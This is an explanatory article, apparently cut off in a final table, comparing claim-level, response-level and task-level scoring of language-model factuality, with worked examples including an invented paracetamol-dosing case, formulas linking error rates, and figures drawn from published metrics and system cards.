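# How the unit of analysis changes conclusions in factuality evaluation

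## Claims, responses and tasks: three ways to count factual errors

Factuality evaluation measures how often a language model's answers are true. A language model is a program that has learned to write text from a very large amount of existing text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. People ask these chatbots about medicine, law, history and what to buy. The answers are fluent, but some of the claims in them are false. Developers therefore publish factuality scores for new models, and researchers and customers use the scores to compare models.

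When evaluators score factuality, they can count individual statements, whole answers, or how often answers did the job the user needed them for. What they count is called the unit of analysis, and it can determine how accurate a model looks, whether a new version seems better than the old one, and which of two models seems safer.

Counting errors by claim, response or task gives the same result for a short factual question. For example, one test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) asks who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The correct answer, Tommy Morgan, is a single claim that makes up the whole response and gives the user everything they wanted. Graders usually mark such an answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Not attempted" covers abstention, when the model declines to answer instead of guessing. The three units can give different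 results when answers run to several sentences, as most chatbot answers do.

### The three units

A claim is a single statement in an answer, one that someone can check as true or false. The claim-level error rate is the share of checked claims that are false or unsupported.

A response is the whole answer to one question. The response-level error rate is the share of responses with at least one error of a stated severity. The severity has to be part of the definition because a test that fails a response for any error is very different from one that fails it only for dangerous errors. Cheng and colleagues use the strict kind of test in the part of their suite that deals with supplied documents, where a single unsupported claim makes the whole response count as inaccurate.

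A task is what the user was trying to get done. A task-level score records whether the answer gave what the task required, such as the right final answer or all the needed actions. Someone has to write those requirements before scoring starts, and much of the debate about task-level scores is over who writes them and how.

Tests in use often mix the units. The same document test also disqualifies responses that avoid the question. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy in a report, and receives one sentence saying that wind is clean and renewable but has some challenges. The sentence contains nothing false, but it fails because it does not do what the user asked. The response-level score therefore includes a task-level judgement.

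### Accuracy about the world and faithfulness to a document

An evaluator must also choose what to check answers against. Accuracy means agreement with established outside sources, while faithfulness means agreement with a document the user supplied. Suppose a user pastes in a medicine leaflet with a misprinted dose and asks for a summary. A summary that repeats the misprint is faithful but inaccurate, and silently correcting the dose reverses both judgments.

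*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the games took place according to the document, a model that answers "Paris" gives the true location but contradicts the document. In the opposite example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. That answer is out of date but consistent with the model's training data.

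Researchers define "hallucination" differently. Bang and colleagues use it only for output that conflicts with the model's input or its training data, and use "factuality" for correctness against outside sources. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "hallucination" for both, with the labels "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination". Two reported "hallucination rates" may therefore measure different things even when they use the same unit.

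### From an answer to a score

The usual way to check a long answer has four stages and ends with a tally. Large language models (LLMs) now handle most of this process. An LLM that extracts claims, checks them or scores an answer is called an LLM grader.

The procedure starts with decomposition, which splits an answer into atomic claims, each meant to hold a single piece of information. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, add that a checker should be able to verify each claim without reading the rest of the response. For example, a grader would probably get three claims from the sentence "Swallow one or two 500 mg tablets, wait at least four hours before the next dose, and stop at eight in 24 hours." Another grader might get two or four, and the number affects the score.

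The next stage restores context. "Stop at eight in 24 hours" is unclear by itself, so the grader rewrites it as "An adult should take no more than eight 500 mg paracetamol tablets in 24 hours." In the version Niwa and colleagues use, the grader replaces pronouns and incomplete names, restores missing times, causes and comparisons, and then checks that the result is concrete enough to verify.

The grader then searches Wikipedia, the open web or a fixed collection of documents for evidence that bears on each claim. Niwa and colleagues accept only sites on a list of accountable publishers, and they leave out two fact-checking sites because an article there might reveal the verdict. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by models, searches using only the name of the article's subject, so that the article's wording cannot bias the search towards pages that agree with it.

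The grader then labels each claim against the evidence. The simplest scheme has two labels. In *FACTCORRECTOR*, Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) call a claim supported if at least one passage in the source supports it beyond debate, and not supported otherwise. Other schemes have three labels, which are supported, refuted, and not enough information. *LLMpedia* uses three because two would group claims that the evidence contradicts with claims that it never mentions. With two labels, an invented dose and a true remark about an obscure village pharmacy would count as the same kind of failure. The correct label can also depend on the date, as when a claim names a company's chief executive, so Niwa and colleagues give the checker a reference time.

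The labels are then combined into a score, most commonly factual precision, which is the share of an answer's claims that are supported. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) write this as *P* = *S*/*T*, where *T* is the number of claims in the answer and *S* is the number that are supported. Metrics such as FActScore and VeriScore automate versions of this procedure.

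### Precision and recall, commission and omission

Plain precision gives every claim the same weight, which is awkward when some claims have little to do with the question. Amatya and colleagues point out that the common metrics credit a supported claim whether or not it is relevant. Precision without relevance labels also counts all errors the same. Niwa and colleagues give the example of a question about whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. A false claim about the call itself makes the answer wrong, while a false claim about hospital charges afterwards is an error in a side detail. They label claims as main, supplementary or irrelevant to distinguish such errors.

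Factual recall is the share of the facts an answer should include that it does include. To compute it, an evaluator needs a list of those facts, and deciding what belongs on the list is a matter of judgement. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, note that if a user asks which traditional dishes use some ingredient, two good answers may name different dishes, so the list cannot require any particular dish.

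Several papers use "recall" for a quantity that needs no such list. Amatya and colleagues and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues define it as min(1, *S*/*K*), where *S* is the number of supported claims in an answer and *K* is a target for that number, often the median for a set of answers. This measure depends only on how many supported claims an answer makes, so an answer can get full marks while leaving out the fact the user needed. Recall in the sense of coverage is stricter, and it is the kind that matters for omissions.

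Precision reflects errors of commission, where a model says or recommends something wrong, and recall reflects errors of omission, where it leaves out something the user needed. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to medical advice, where precision falls when a model recommends inappropriate actions and recall falls when it leaves out appropriate ones. The paper also weights errors by severity, so an error counts for more when it could do more damage.

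### An invented example: three answers about a painkiller

Suppose a user with a bad cold asks how to safely take paracetamol, a common painkiller known in the United States as acetaminophen or by the brand name Tylenol. Three imaginary models each reply with exactly ten claims. The medical facts in this example come from *Paracetamol for adults*, by Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and *Don't Overuse Acetaminophen*, by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

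| Claim | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol helps with pain and high temperature | true | true | true |
| Shops and pharmacies sell most types | true | true | true |
| Tablets for adults usually contain 500 mg | true | true | true |
| Adults can take the tablets with or without food | true | true | true |
| One dose is one or two 500 mg tablets | true | true | true |
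| Leave at least four hours between doses | true | true | true |
| Take no more than eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours | true | **false** (gives twelve) | true |
| Too much can damage the liver | true | true | true |
| Avoid cold and flu remedies that also contain paracetamol | true | true | *absent* |
| The Tylenol brand dates from 1955 | **false** (gives 1965) | true | true |
| Adults can take paracetamol with ibuprofen if they need to | *absent* | *absent* | true |

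Answer A gets a brand's age wrong, which could not hurt anyone. Answer B allows twelve tablets (6,000 mg) a day, but the FDA's daily limit for adults is 4,000 mg across all the medicines a person takes.

Answer C contains no false statement. But eight tablets already come to 4,000 mg, so a user who takes the maximum dose in C and then takes a cold remedy containing the same drug goes over the limit. This mistake is easy to make because more than 600 medicines contain the drug, according to the FDA. The early signs of an overdose can also look like the cold or flu the user already has.

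| Test | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim accuracy | 90% | 90% | 100% | C first, A and B level |
| Response test: no errors of any kind | fail | fail | pass | C first, A and B level |
| Response test: no serious errors | pass | fail | pass | A and C level, B last |
| Task test: can this user dose safely? | pass | fail | fail | A first, B and C level |

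The strict response test ranks the answers in the same order as the claim count. No answer here has more than one error, so both measures only separate the answer with no errors from the other two. If the response test counts only serious errors, all three units give different rankings, because each ties a different pair of answers.

The overall rates differ just as much. Across the three answers, the claim-level error rate is 2 in 30, or about 7 percent. The response-level error rate is 67 percent if any error counts and 33 percent if only serious ones do, and two of the three answers fail the task. If a developer replaced a model that wrote answers like A with one that wrote answers like C, they could truthfully report that claim accuracy had risen from 90 to 100 percent, even though this user would no longer get the warning they needed.

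Recall measures part of what the claim count leaves out. If the checklist for safe dosing has four points (the size of a dose, the gap between doses, the daily maximum, and the warning about other medicines), answer A covers all four, and B and C each cover three. Some papers use "recall" for a capped count of supported claims instead. With a target of ten supported claims, C gets full marks for both precision and this kind of recall, even though it omits a point on the checklist.

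B contradicts the fourth point while C omits it, and a score can reflect that difference. Chen and colleagues give 1 for a point that an answer meets, 0 for a missing one and −2 for one that the answer contradicts, and they count each contradicted point twice in the divisor. If the four points are equally important, A scores 4/4 = 1, C scores 3/4 = 0.75, and B scores (3 − 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.2. This produces a fourth ordering, A then C then B. The penalty is based on the view that a cautious answer should score higher than a confidently wrong one. That is debatable for this user, since B and C could lead to the same overdose.

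A weakness of the task test is that its result depends on how the task is written. A passes because the task was to keep an ordinary adult with a cold under the daily limit. But A leaves out the NHS page's warning that people who weigh less than 50 kg may need a lower dose, so it would fail if the task were written for someone that light. C would pass if the task were written for someone with toothache and no other medicine in the house.

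### Four points in dispute

The example assumes ten claims per answer, but in practice the grader has to decide how to divide each answer. If a grader had divided answer B into twenty claims, its one dangerous error would have lowered the score by 5 percentage points instead of 10. The first dispute is over how much such choices change published scores and whether they change which model scores highest.

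Claim counts also miss omissions. Answer C left out a warning, so the claim checker had no text to examine. Some evaluators think adding a good checklist to the claim count solves this, and others think the problem shows that the claim is the wrong unit.

Misleading framing means selecting, ordering or wording true statements so that a reader draws a false conclusion. According to the NHS page, paracetamol very rarely causes side effects in people who take it correctly, and one extra dose is unlikely to cause problems. An answer that opened with these accurate statements and omitted the overdose advice would pass every claim check, but might well leave a reader careless about the dose limit. Evaluators disagree about whether a factuality score should reflect such framing, and about how a grader could detect it reliably.

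The last dispute is about whether answers with better factuality scores leave users better off, as people often assume when they read a score as a measure of safety. In the invented case, the answer with the best claim score could put its reader in hospital. Whether real models and users show the same pattern has to be tested, and may depend on how serious the errors are and what people do with the advice.

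## The case for scoring individual claims

Supporters of claim-level scoring point out that long answers mix true and false statements. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired people to check short biographies written by three AI systems. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 pieces of information each, an average of 4.4 per sentence, and 40 percent of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces.

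A single verdict on an answer that mixes true and false statements discards most of what the checkers learned. Min and colleagues illustrate this with two biographies, one with two thirds of its facts right and the other with a tenth. If every statement must be right for an answer to pass, both score zero, and a developer whose model improved from the second to the first would see no progress. An evaluator could add a "partly supported" label, but Min and colleagues argue that people apply such labels subjectively and often disagree. Scoring each fact separately gives the two biographies 66.7 and 10 percent.

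Claim labels also show where the errors are. ChatGPT's score fell from 80 percent to 16 percent as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure, and all three systems made more errors towards the end of an answer. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used claim labels to investigate why longer answers are less accurate. The evidence supported 94.5 percent of the facts in GPT-4o's biographies when they asked for 100 words, and 90.5 percent when they asked for 500.

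One possible explanation was that an early mistake leads a model into further ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this by making the first sentence of each biography false and letting the model continue from there. The second sentence was only half a percentage point less accurate than before, and the text after the first sentence was slightly more accurate. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it wrote about several, so they concluded that it was using up the facts it knew well. Scoring each biography only as a pass or fail would not have been enough to distinguish these explanations.

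Labels on individual claims can also help repair an answer. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues send the false and unverified claims to a second model, together with the evidence against the false ones, and ask it to rewrite the answer. In their worked example, precision rises from 0.42 to 0.93.

Developers can also use scores for individual claims in training. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) trains a model to prefer answers whose facts recur across several of its answers to the same question, and penalizes facts that do not recur. Without the penalty, training favoured longer answers. A variant that always preferred the shortest answer produced very few facts and scored poorly on precision.

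### Do people agree better on small units?

Some evidence for small units comes from *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), which collected two kinds of human rating for 120 long summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. In one, three raters scored each summary's faithfulness as a whole. In the other, three raters judged its clauses one by one as faithful or not, and the researchers averaged the results.

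On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 for whole-summary scores to 6.8 for clause-level scores on the stories, and from 14.0 to 7.8 across all the settings. Raters could also skip half of the clauses and still rank the summaries in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean an identical order).

Part of this gain comes from averaging, since the mean of many yes-or-no judgments varies less than one overall impression. For the story summaries, the researchers also took the whole-summary scores from an earlier study and recruited separate raters for the clauses. Rating clauses made the comparison more precise but put the summarization systems in the same order as rating whole summaries.

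### FActScore

Min and colleagues turned the argument for small units into a metric, FActScore, which later ones adapted. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt it with openly available models and describe the original software in detail. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator asks a model for a biography of a named person and sets aside any reply in which the model abstains.
2. A language model splits each sentence of the biography into atomic facts.
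3. For each fact, a search program finds the five most relevant passages in Wikipedia.
4. A language model reads the passages and the fact, and answers "True or False?" In some versions, a separate statistical check of the fact's wording must also pass before the fact counts as supported.
5. The share of supported facts is the score for that biography, and the average over all the biographies is the model's score.

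The calculation assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. They define the score as agreement with a chosen source, so it does not measure whether the source is right. In their human evaluation, InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, 71.5 percent.

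A model can raise this kind of score by writing less. In an example from *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024), an answer whose only fact is correct scores 100 percent, while an answer with 99 correct facts out of 100 scores 99 percent. The FActScore software therefore includes a length penalty. By default, it lowers the scores only of answers with fewer than ten facts, according to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a software index. In the tests by Min and colleagues, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, although GPT-4 averaged 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT averaged 37.

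### SAFE and LongFact

Biographies are a narrow test. LongFact, which Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, covers 38 topics with prompts that GPT-4 wrote. Some prompts ask about specific objects, such as a person or place, and others ask about broad concepts. Evaluators usually add an instruction to give as many details and examples as possible.

Wei and colleagues also introduced a grader called SAFE, which checks claims against Google Search. It first extracts claims with much the same prompt as FActScore. It then rewrites each claim to make sense on its own and removes claims that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it writes and runs five search queries by default, then decides whether the results support the claim.

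SAFE's rewriting and wider search can fix two weaknesses that Zhao and colleagues identify in FActScore. One biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore may extract this claim without the film's title. Even with the title, Flaherty's Wikipedia page does not support the claim, though the film's page does. But SAFE is slower and more expensive: Zhao and colleagues measured nearly 29 minutes and 49 cents per response when SAFE checked claims one after another, compared with 40 seconds and 2 cents for FActScore.

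### VeriScore

Both earlier metrics assume that a checker could verify every statement in an answer. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that this assumption fails outside biographies. One answer in their study compares the plant pigment betacyanin to a superhero's cape, and SAFE extracted the comparison as a claim to check. Their metric, VeriScore, extracts only statements that describe a single event or state and include the details, such as time and place, that identify it. It skips advice, opinions and fiction.

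VeriScore's extractor processes the answer one sentence at a time, with up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence as context, so it can replace pronouns without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query, and a language model compares the claim with up to ten results. Raters choosing between the two metrics' claim lists preferred VeriScore's in 93 percent of 360 judgments.

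VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if the evidence contradicts it or fails to settle it. When people checked 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55 percent, contradicted about 3 percent and were inconclusive for the other 42 percent. One inconclusive claim was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. Song and colleagues searched extensively and found nothing for or against it. An answer with 60 percent precision on this metric may therefore contain far fewer than 40 percent false claims.

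Researchers still use VeriScore. *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds on it to make checking faster, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as the main metric, with GPT-5 as the grader.

### Combining precision with a target number of claims

SAFE and VeriScore deal with very short answers by combining precision, *P* = *S*/*T*, with the capped count of supported claims, or recall up to *K*, *R* = min(1, *S*/*K*). As before, *S* of an answer's *T* claims are supported. The combined score is:

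F1@*K* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* = 0

This is the harmonic mean of *P* and *R*, which stays low if either of them is low. Take two answers with the target set at *K* = 64:

| | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 45 | 20 |
| Unsupported claims | 5 | 0 |
| Precision | 45/50 = 0.90 | 20/20 = 1.00 |
| Recall up to 64 | 45/64 = 0.70 | 20/64 = 0.31 |
| F1@64 | 0.79 | 0.48 |

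The short answer has perfect precision but a much lower overall score. Supporters think this is correct because the long answer gives the reader more than twice as many supported facts, even though it also includes five unsupported ones.

But the result depends on *K*. With *K* = 32 the long answer still scores higher, 0.95 to 0.77, but for any *K* up to 22 the short answer does. Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims per response across all the models in a test, which gave 32 for LongFact and 11 for a set of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. *FactAlign* (2024), which trains models for factuality, uses *K* = 100 on LongFact. Under the median rule, adding several wordy models to a comparison can raise *K* and so lower the score of a concise model whose answers have not changed.

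F1@*K* can also reward guessing. While an answer has fewer than *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (*T* + *K*). Adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is greater than *S* / (*T* + *K*), which is half the current score. For the long answer in the table, this threshold is 45/114, or about 39 percent, so a model could raise its expected score by adding a claim that was more likely unsupported than supported.

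Response length has affected comparisons between models. In tests by Song and colleagues, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had an average F1@*K* of 43.5, compared with 56.0 for the June version. They attribute the drop to shorter responses, as the newer version averaged about 9 sentences and the older one 16. They accept that F1@*K* favours longer outputs and say it is debatable whether longer answers are always better.

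### Pooled and per-answer averages

A claim-level error rate also depends on how the evaluator averages across answers. Suppose a model gives one answer with 1 error in 2 claims and another with no errors in 18 claims. The error rates for the two answers are 50 and 0 percent, so their mean is 25 percent. Pooling the claims gives 1 error in 20, or 5 percent.

The choice can even reverse a comparison between two models:

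| | Short answer | Long answer | Mean of per-answer rates | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1 error in 2 claims | 0 errors in 18 claims | 25% | 5% |
| Model Y | 0 errors in 2 claims | 2 errors in 18 claims | 5.6% | 10% |

The per-answer mean weights every question equally, which suits an evaluator who wants to know how reliable a typical answer is. The pooled rate weights every claim equally, which means it depends mostly on long answers. FActScore and VeriScore both average over answers.

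### How closely automatic graders match people

Claim-level scoring is affordable only if software can do most of the checking. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography for human checking. Human checkers also sometimes disagree. In that study, two people labelled a tenth of the facts and agreed on 96 percent for InstructGPT, 90 percent for ChatGPT and 88 percent for Perplexity AI. Song and colleagues gave three people 50 claims with their search results, and all three chose the same label for 82 percent of the claims.

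Min and colleagues report that their automatic version came within 2 percentage points of the human scores, but only by using different graders for different models. The grader that worked best for InstructGPT and ChatGPT was off by 1.4 and 0.4 points for those models, but by 9.9 points for Perplexity AI.

A grader can also get the total right while mislabelling many claims, if its mistakes cancel out. Min and colleagues found that a ChatGPT-based grader labelled individual facts more accurately than one based on the open model LLaMA. But its total was often less accurate, because most of its mistakes were unsupported facts that it marked as supported. An accurate total is therefore not enough for other uses of claim labels, such as correcting an answer, which requires the right label for each claim.

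Zhao and colleagues tested the graders on individual facts. Three people with full internet access checked 786 facts from biographies, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. FActScore agreed with it on 70 percent of facts and SAFE on 84 percent. Their own grader, BAFE, reached 89 percent by checking Wikipedia first and searching Google only for facts that Wikipedia did not support. FActScore's agreement was low partly because it checks only whether Wikipedia supports a fact.

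Changing the grader can shift scores substantially without changing how models compare. When Lage and Ostermann replaced the language models inside FActScore, GPT-4's score fell from 73.1 to 50.1 percent, but across the ten models they scored, the new scores correlated with the old ones at over 0.99. Scores from different graders are therefore not comparable, and changes in how a grader extracts claims add to the problem.

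### GPT-5 and later models

Developers use the claim-level approach in system cards, the documents in which they report tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes results on prompts from LongFact and FActScore. The table compares gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, with OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3.

| Model | Web browsing | LongFact concepts | LongFact objects | FActScore biographies |
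|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | on | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| o3 | on | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | off | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| o3 | off | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |

These are claim-level error rates. OpenAI reports that the newer model's rate with browsing is about one-sixth of the older model's on all three sets. The largest absolute drop OpenAI reports is for biographies without browsing, from about one claim in four to one in 27.

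OpenAI used o3 to grade the answers in two steps. First, o3 listed every factual claim relevant to the prompt, rewriting each as a sentence that made sense alone and leaving out repeats. OpenAI then divided the claims into groups of ten and gave each group to another copy of o3, together with the original question and answer. This copy could search the web up to three times per claim, and marked each one true, false or unsure. It could see the original answer, so OpenAI told it not to count errors caused only by the first step misstating a claim.

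The grader was also one of the models being compared, although it had to search the web for evidence. OpenAI reported only error rates for these prompts, without the recall component of F1@*K*, so the results do not show whether the models gave similar amounts of information.

OpenAI used a separate grader for ordinary ChatGPT conversations and asked people to check the claims it extracted. The people agreed with the grader on 75 percent of the claims. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. The 75 percent figure does not apply to the o3 procedure, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were false. If 5 percent were false, a grader that marked every claim true would agree with an accurate checker 95 percent of the time.

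OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.4 on prompts from ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. GPT-5.5's claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3 percent less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. A supporter of claim-level scoring would count this as clear progress, because users got more information and the claims were more likely to be correct.

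In August 2026 OpenAI updated the models behind ChatGPT. *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) gives results for three sets of difficult prompts: conversations with many factual claims, conversations that users had flagged for errors, and medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI measured both the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one. Error rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger of the two new models, were roughly 60 percent lower than for GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets.

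### Which facts count

Precision and recall up to *K* treat supported facts as interchangeable, which supporters of claim-level scoring concede is a limitation. Min and colleagues give the example of a high-precision biography of Mary I of England that describes how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. They left recall to future work and recommended reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts alongside FActScore.

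Later work lists the facts an answer needs in advance. Chen and colleagues sort them into three levels of importance, which carry 60, 30 and 10 percent of the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models they tested in 2026, with 58.7 percent.

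## The case for scoring whole responses

Supporters of response-level scoring begin with how people use answers. Nothing in a chatbot's answer shows the user which claims are false, and the user usually acts on all of it. Suppose someone asks how to appeal against a parking fine and receives ten claims, nine of them true. Scoring by claim gives this answer 90 percent, but if the false claim is the deadline, the appeal arrives late and the other nine are of no use.

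Errors also take up the user's time. A careful reader who knows that an answer may contain an error, but not where, has to check every claim, whether the answer has one error or three. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) advises users to double-check answers for anything critical. The share of answers with at least one error measures how often that check would find one.

A low claim-level error rate can mean that many answers contain an error. OpenAI reported a claim-level error rate of 1.0 percent for gpt-5-thinking's biographies with web browsing on. Min and colleagues found that GPT-4's biographies contained an average of 61 claims. If each of gpt-5-thinking's biographies also contained 61 claims and the errors were distributed randomly, 46 percent of the biographies would contain at least one error.

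### All-or-nothing scoring in FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding is the document test in the suite by Cheng and colleagues, and is now in its second version. Each item gives the model a document and a request, and the model has to answer from the document. LLM graders then judge the answer in two steps:

1. **Eligibility.** The graders decide whether the answer deals with the request properly. The one-sentence answer about wind energy would fail here.
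2. **Grounding.** The graders decide whether the document supports the answer's factual claims. One unsupported claim is enough to fail the whole answer.

The score is the share of all answers that pass both steps. Suppose a model writes 200 answers of ten claims each, and 20 answers fail the eligibility step. Of the remaining 180, the document fully supports 126, and the other 54 each contain one unsupported claim. The model scores 126 out of 200, or 63 percent. Yet the document supports 1,746 of the 1,800 claims in the eligible answers, a factual precision of 97 percent.

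The eligibility step matters because an answer with few claims has few chances to be wrong, and a refusal has none. This effect can be large. The GPT-5 system card compares two small OpenAI reasoning models, without web access, on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 percent of the questions right and 75 percent wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22 percent right and only 26 percent wrong, because it declined to answer about half. Many users would prefer the newer model's behaviour, but its much lower error rate does not mean that it can answer more questions correctly.

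All-or-nothing scoring also depends less on how the grader divides an answer into claims. An answer with one false claim fails whether the grader divides it into ten claims or twenty, as long as the grader finds the false one.

### From a claim-level rate to a response-level rate

A simple formula links the two error rates. Suppose that each claim in an answer has the same probability *e* of being false, and that whether one claim is false has no bearing on the others. Each claim is then true with probability 1 − *e*. An answer with *n* claims is free of errors only if all *n* are true, which has probability (1 − *e*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

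response-level error rate = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

| Claim-level error rate | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 22.2% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 92.3% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 99.5% |

When errors are rare, the response-level error rate is close to *n* times the claim-level rate, where *n* is the number of claims per response. It levels off as errors become more common, because a response with several errors is counted only once.

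By the same formula, a developer who wants no more than 5 percent of 20-claim answers to contain an error needs a claim-level error rate of at most about 0.26 percent, or one false claim in 390.

### Clustering, length and severity

Real errors are not independent. They cluster, so some answers contain several and many contain none. Take 100 answers of ten claims each, with 50 false claims in total. The claim-level error rate is 5 percent however those 50 are distributed, but the response-level rate can vary tenfold:

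| Where the 50 false claims fall | Answers with an error | False claims per flawed answer |
|---|---|---|
| One each in 50 answers | 50% | 1 |
| At random | about 40% | about 1.25 |
| Ten each in 5 answers | 5% | 10 |

In every row, the response-level rate equals the average number of false claims per answer (here 0.5) divided by the average number per flawed answer. This holds for any set of answers, whether or not the errors are independent.

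Errors probably cluster partly because some questions are harder than others. ChatGPT's FActScore fell steeply as the people it wrote about became more obscure, so its false claims were concentrated in biographies of little-known people. If half of all questions had a claim-level error rate of 10 percent and the other half had none, the average would still be 5 percent, but only 33 percent of ten-claim answers would contain an error. Errors could also cluster because an early mistake leads to later ones, although Zhao and colleagues found little sign of this when they planted a false first sentence.

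Clustering is also a reason to count flawed responses directly. If errors were independent, evaluators could calculate the response-level rate from the claim-level rate and answer lengths. Because errors cluster, two models with the same claim-level rate and the same answer lengths can expose very different numbers of users to an error.

Variation in length has a similar effect. If half of a model's answers have 2 claims and half have 18, the average is 10. At a claim-level error rate of 5 percent, about 10 percent of the short answers and 60 percent of the long ones would contain an error. Overall, about 35 percent of answers would contain an error, compared with 40 percent if every answer had 10 claims.

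Counting only serious errors lowers the rate much more. If 5 percent of claims are false and one in five of those is a serious error, 1 percent of claims are seriously wrong. With ten claims per answer, 40 percent of answers would contain some error, but fewer than 10 percent would contain a serious one.

### GPT-5 on ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI published claim-level and response-level error rates for GPT-5, measured with browsing on and prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. An LLM grader looked for major and minor errors. The claim-level rate counts both, while the response-level rate counts only answers with at least one major error. OpenAI also charted the average number of correct claims per answer, so readers can estimate the total number of claims and apply the formula.

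| Model | False claims | Correct claims per answer | Total claims per answer (estimated) | Answers with any error (predicted by the formula) | Answers with a major error (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

For gpt-5-thinking, 7.2 correct claims make up 95.5 percent of the total, so the total is about 7.5. The formula gives 1 − 0.955^7.5, or about 29 percent. These estimates assume that OpenAI pooled the claims from all the answers and labelled each one correct or incorrect.

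The predicted rates are three to six times the reported ones, but they cover all errors, while the reported rates cover only major ones. A large share of minor errors could account for the whole gap, so the gap does not measure clustering, although clustering and uneven lengths could account for part of it.

The share of answers with at least one error is not reported, but the published figures put limits on it. For gpt-5-thinking, it is at least 4.8 percent, the share of answers with a major error. The model made about 34 false claims per 100 answers, so at most about 34 percent of its answers contained one. For o3, which made about 112 false claims per 100 answers, the share could be anywhere from 22 to 100 percent.

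The share of claims that were false was 65 percent lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and the share of responses with a major error was 78 percent lower. For gpt-5-main, the faster version of GPT-5, the reductions relative to GPT-4o were 26 and 44 percent. In both comparisons, the reduction is larger when whole responses are scored.

Slightly shorter answers explain part of this. With fewer claims per answer as well as a lower share of false ones, gpt-5-thinking made 70 percent fewer false claims per answer than o3. The rest could be because major errors fell more sharply than minor ones. If major errors occurred independently of one another, about 14 percent of gpt-5-thinking's false claims would have been major, compared with 22 percent of o3's. But the same figures could also arise if gpt-5-thinking's major errors more often occurred together in the same answers.

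The last column is the most useful one for supporters of response-level scoring. It shows that more than one in five answers from o3 contained a major error, compared with about one in 21 from gpt-5-thinking. The claim-level rates do not show this because they combine major and minor errors and do not measure how many answers contained either.

### When the two rates improve by different amounts

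OpenAI's later comparisons show the opposite pattern, with larger gains for claims than for responses. They use different prompts, taken from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, and they count answers with an error of any severity.

| Comparison | Reduction in claim-level error rate | Reduction in response-level error rate | Errors counted for responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking against o3 | 65% | 78% | major |
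| gpt-5-main against GPT-4o | 26% | 44% | major |
| GPT-5.4 against GPT-5.2 | 33% | 18% | any |
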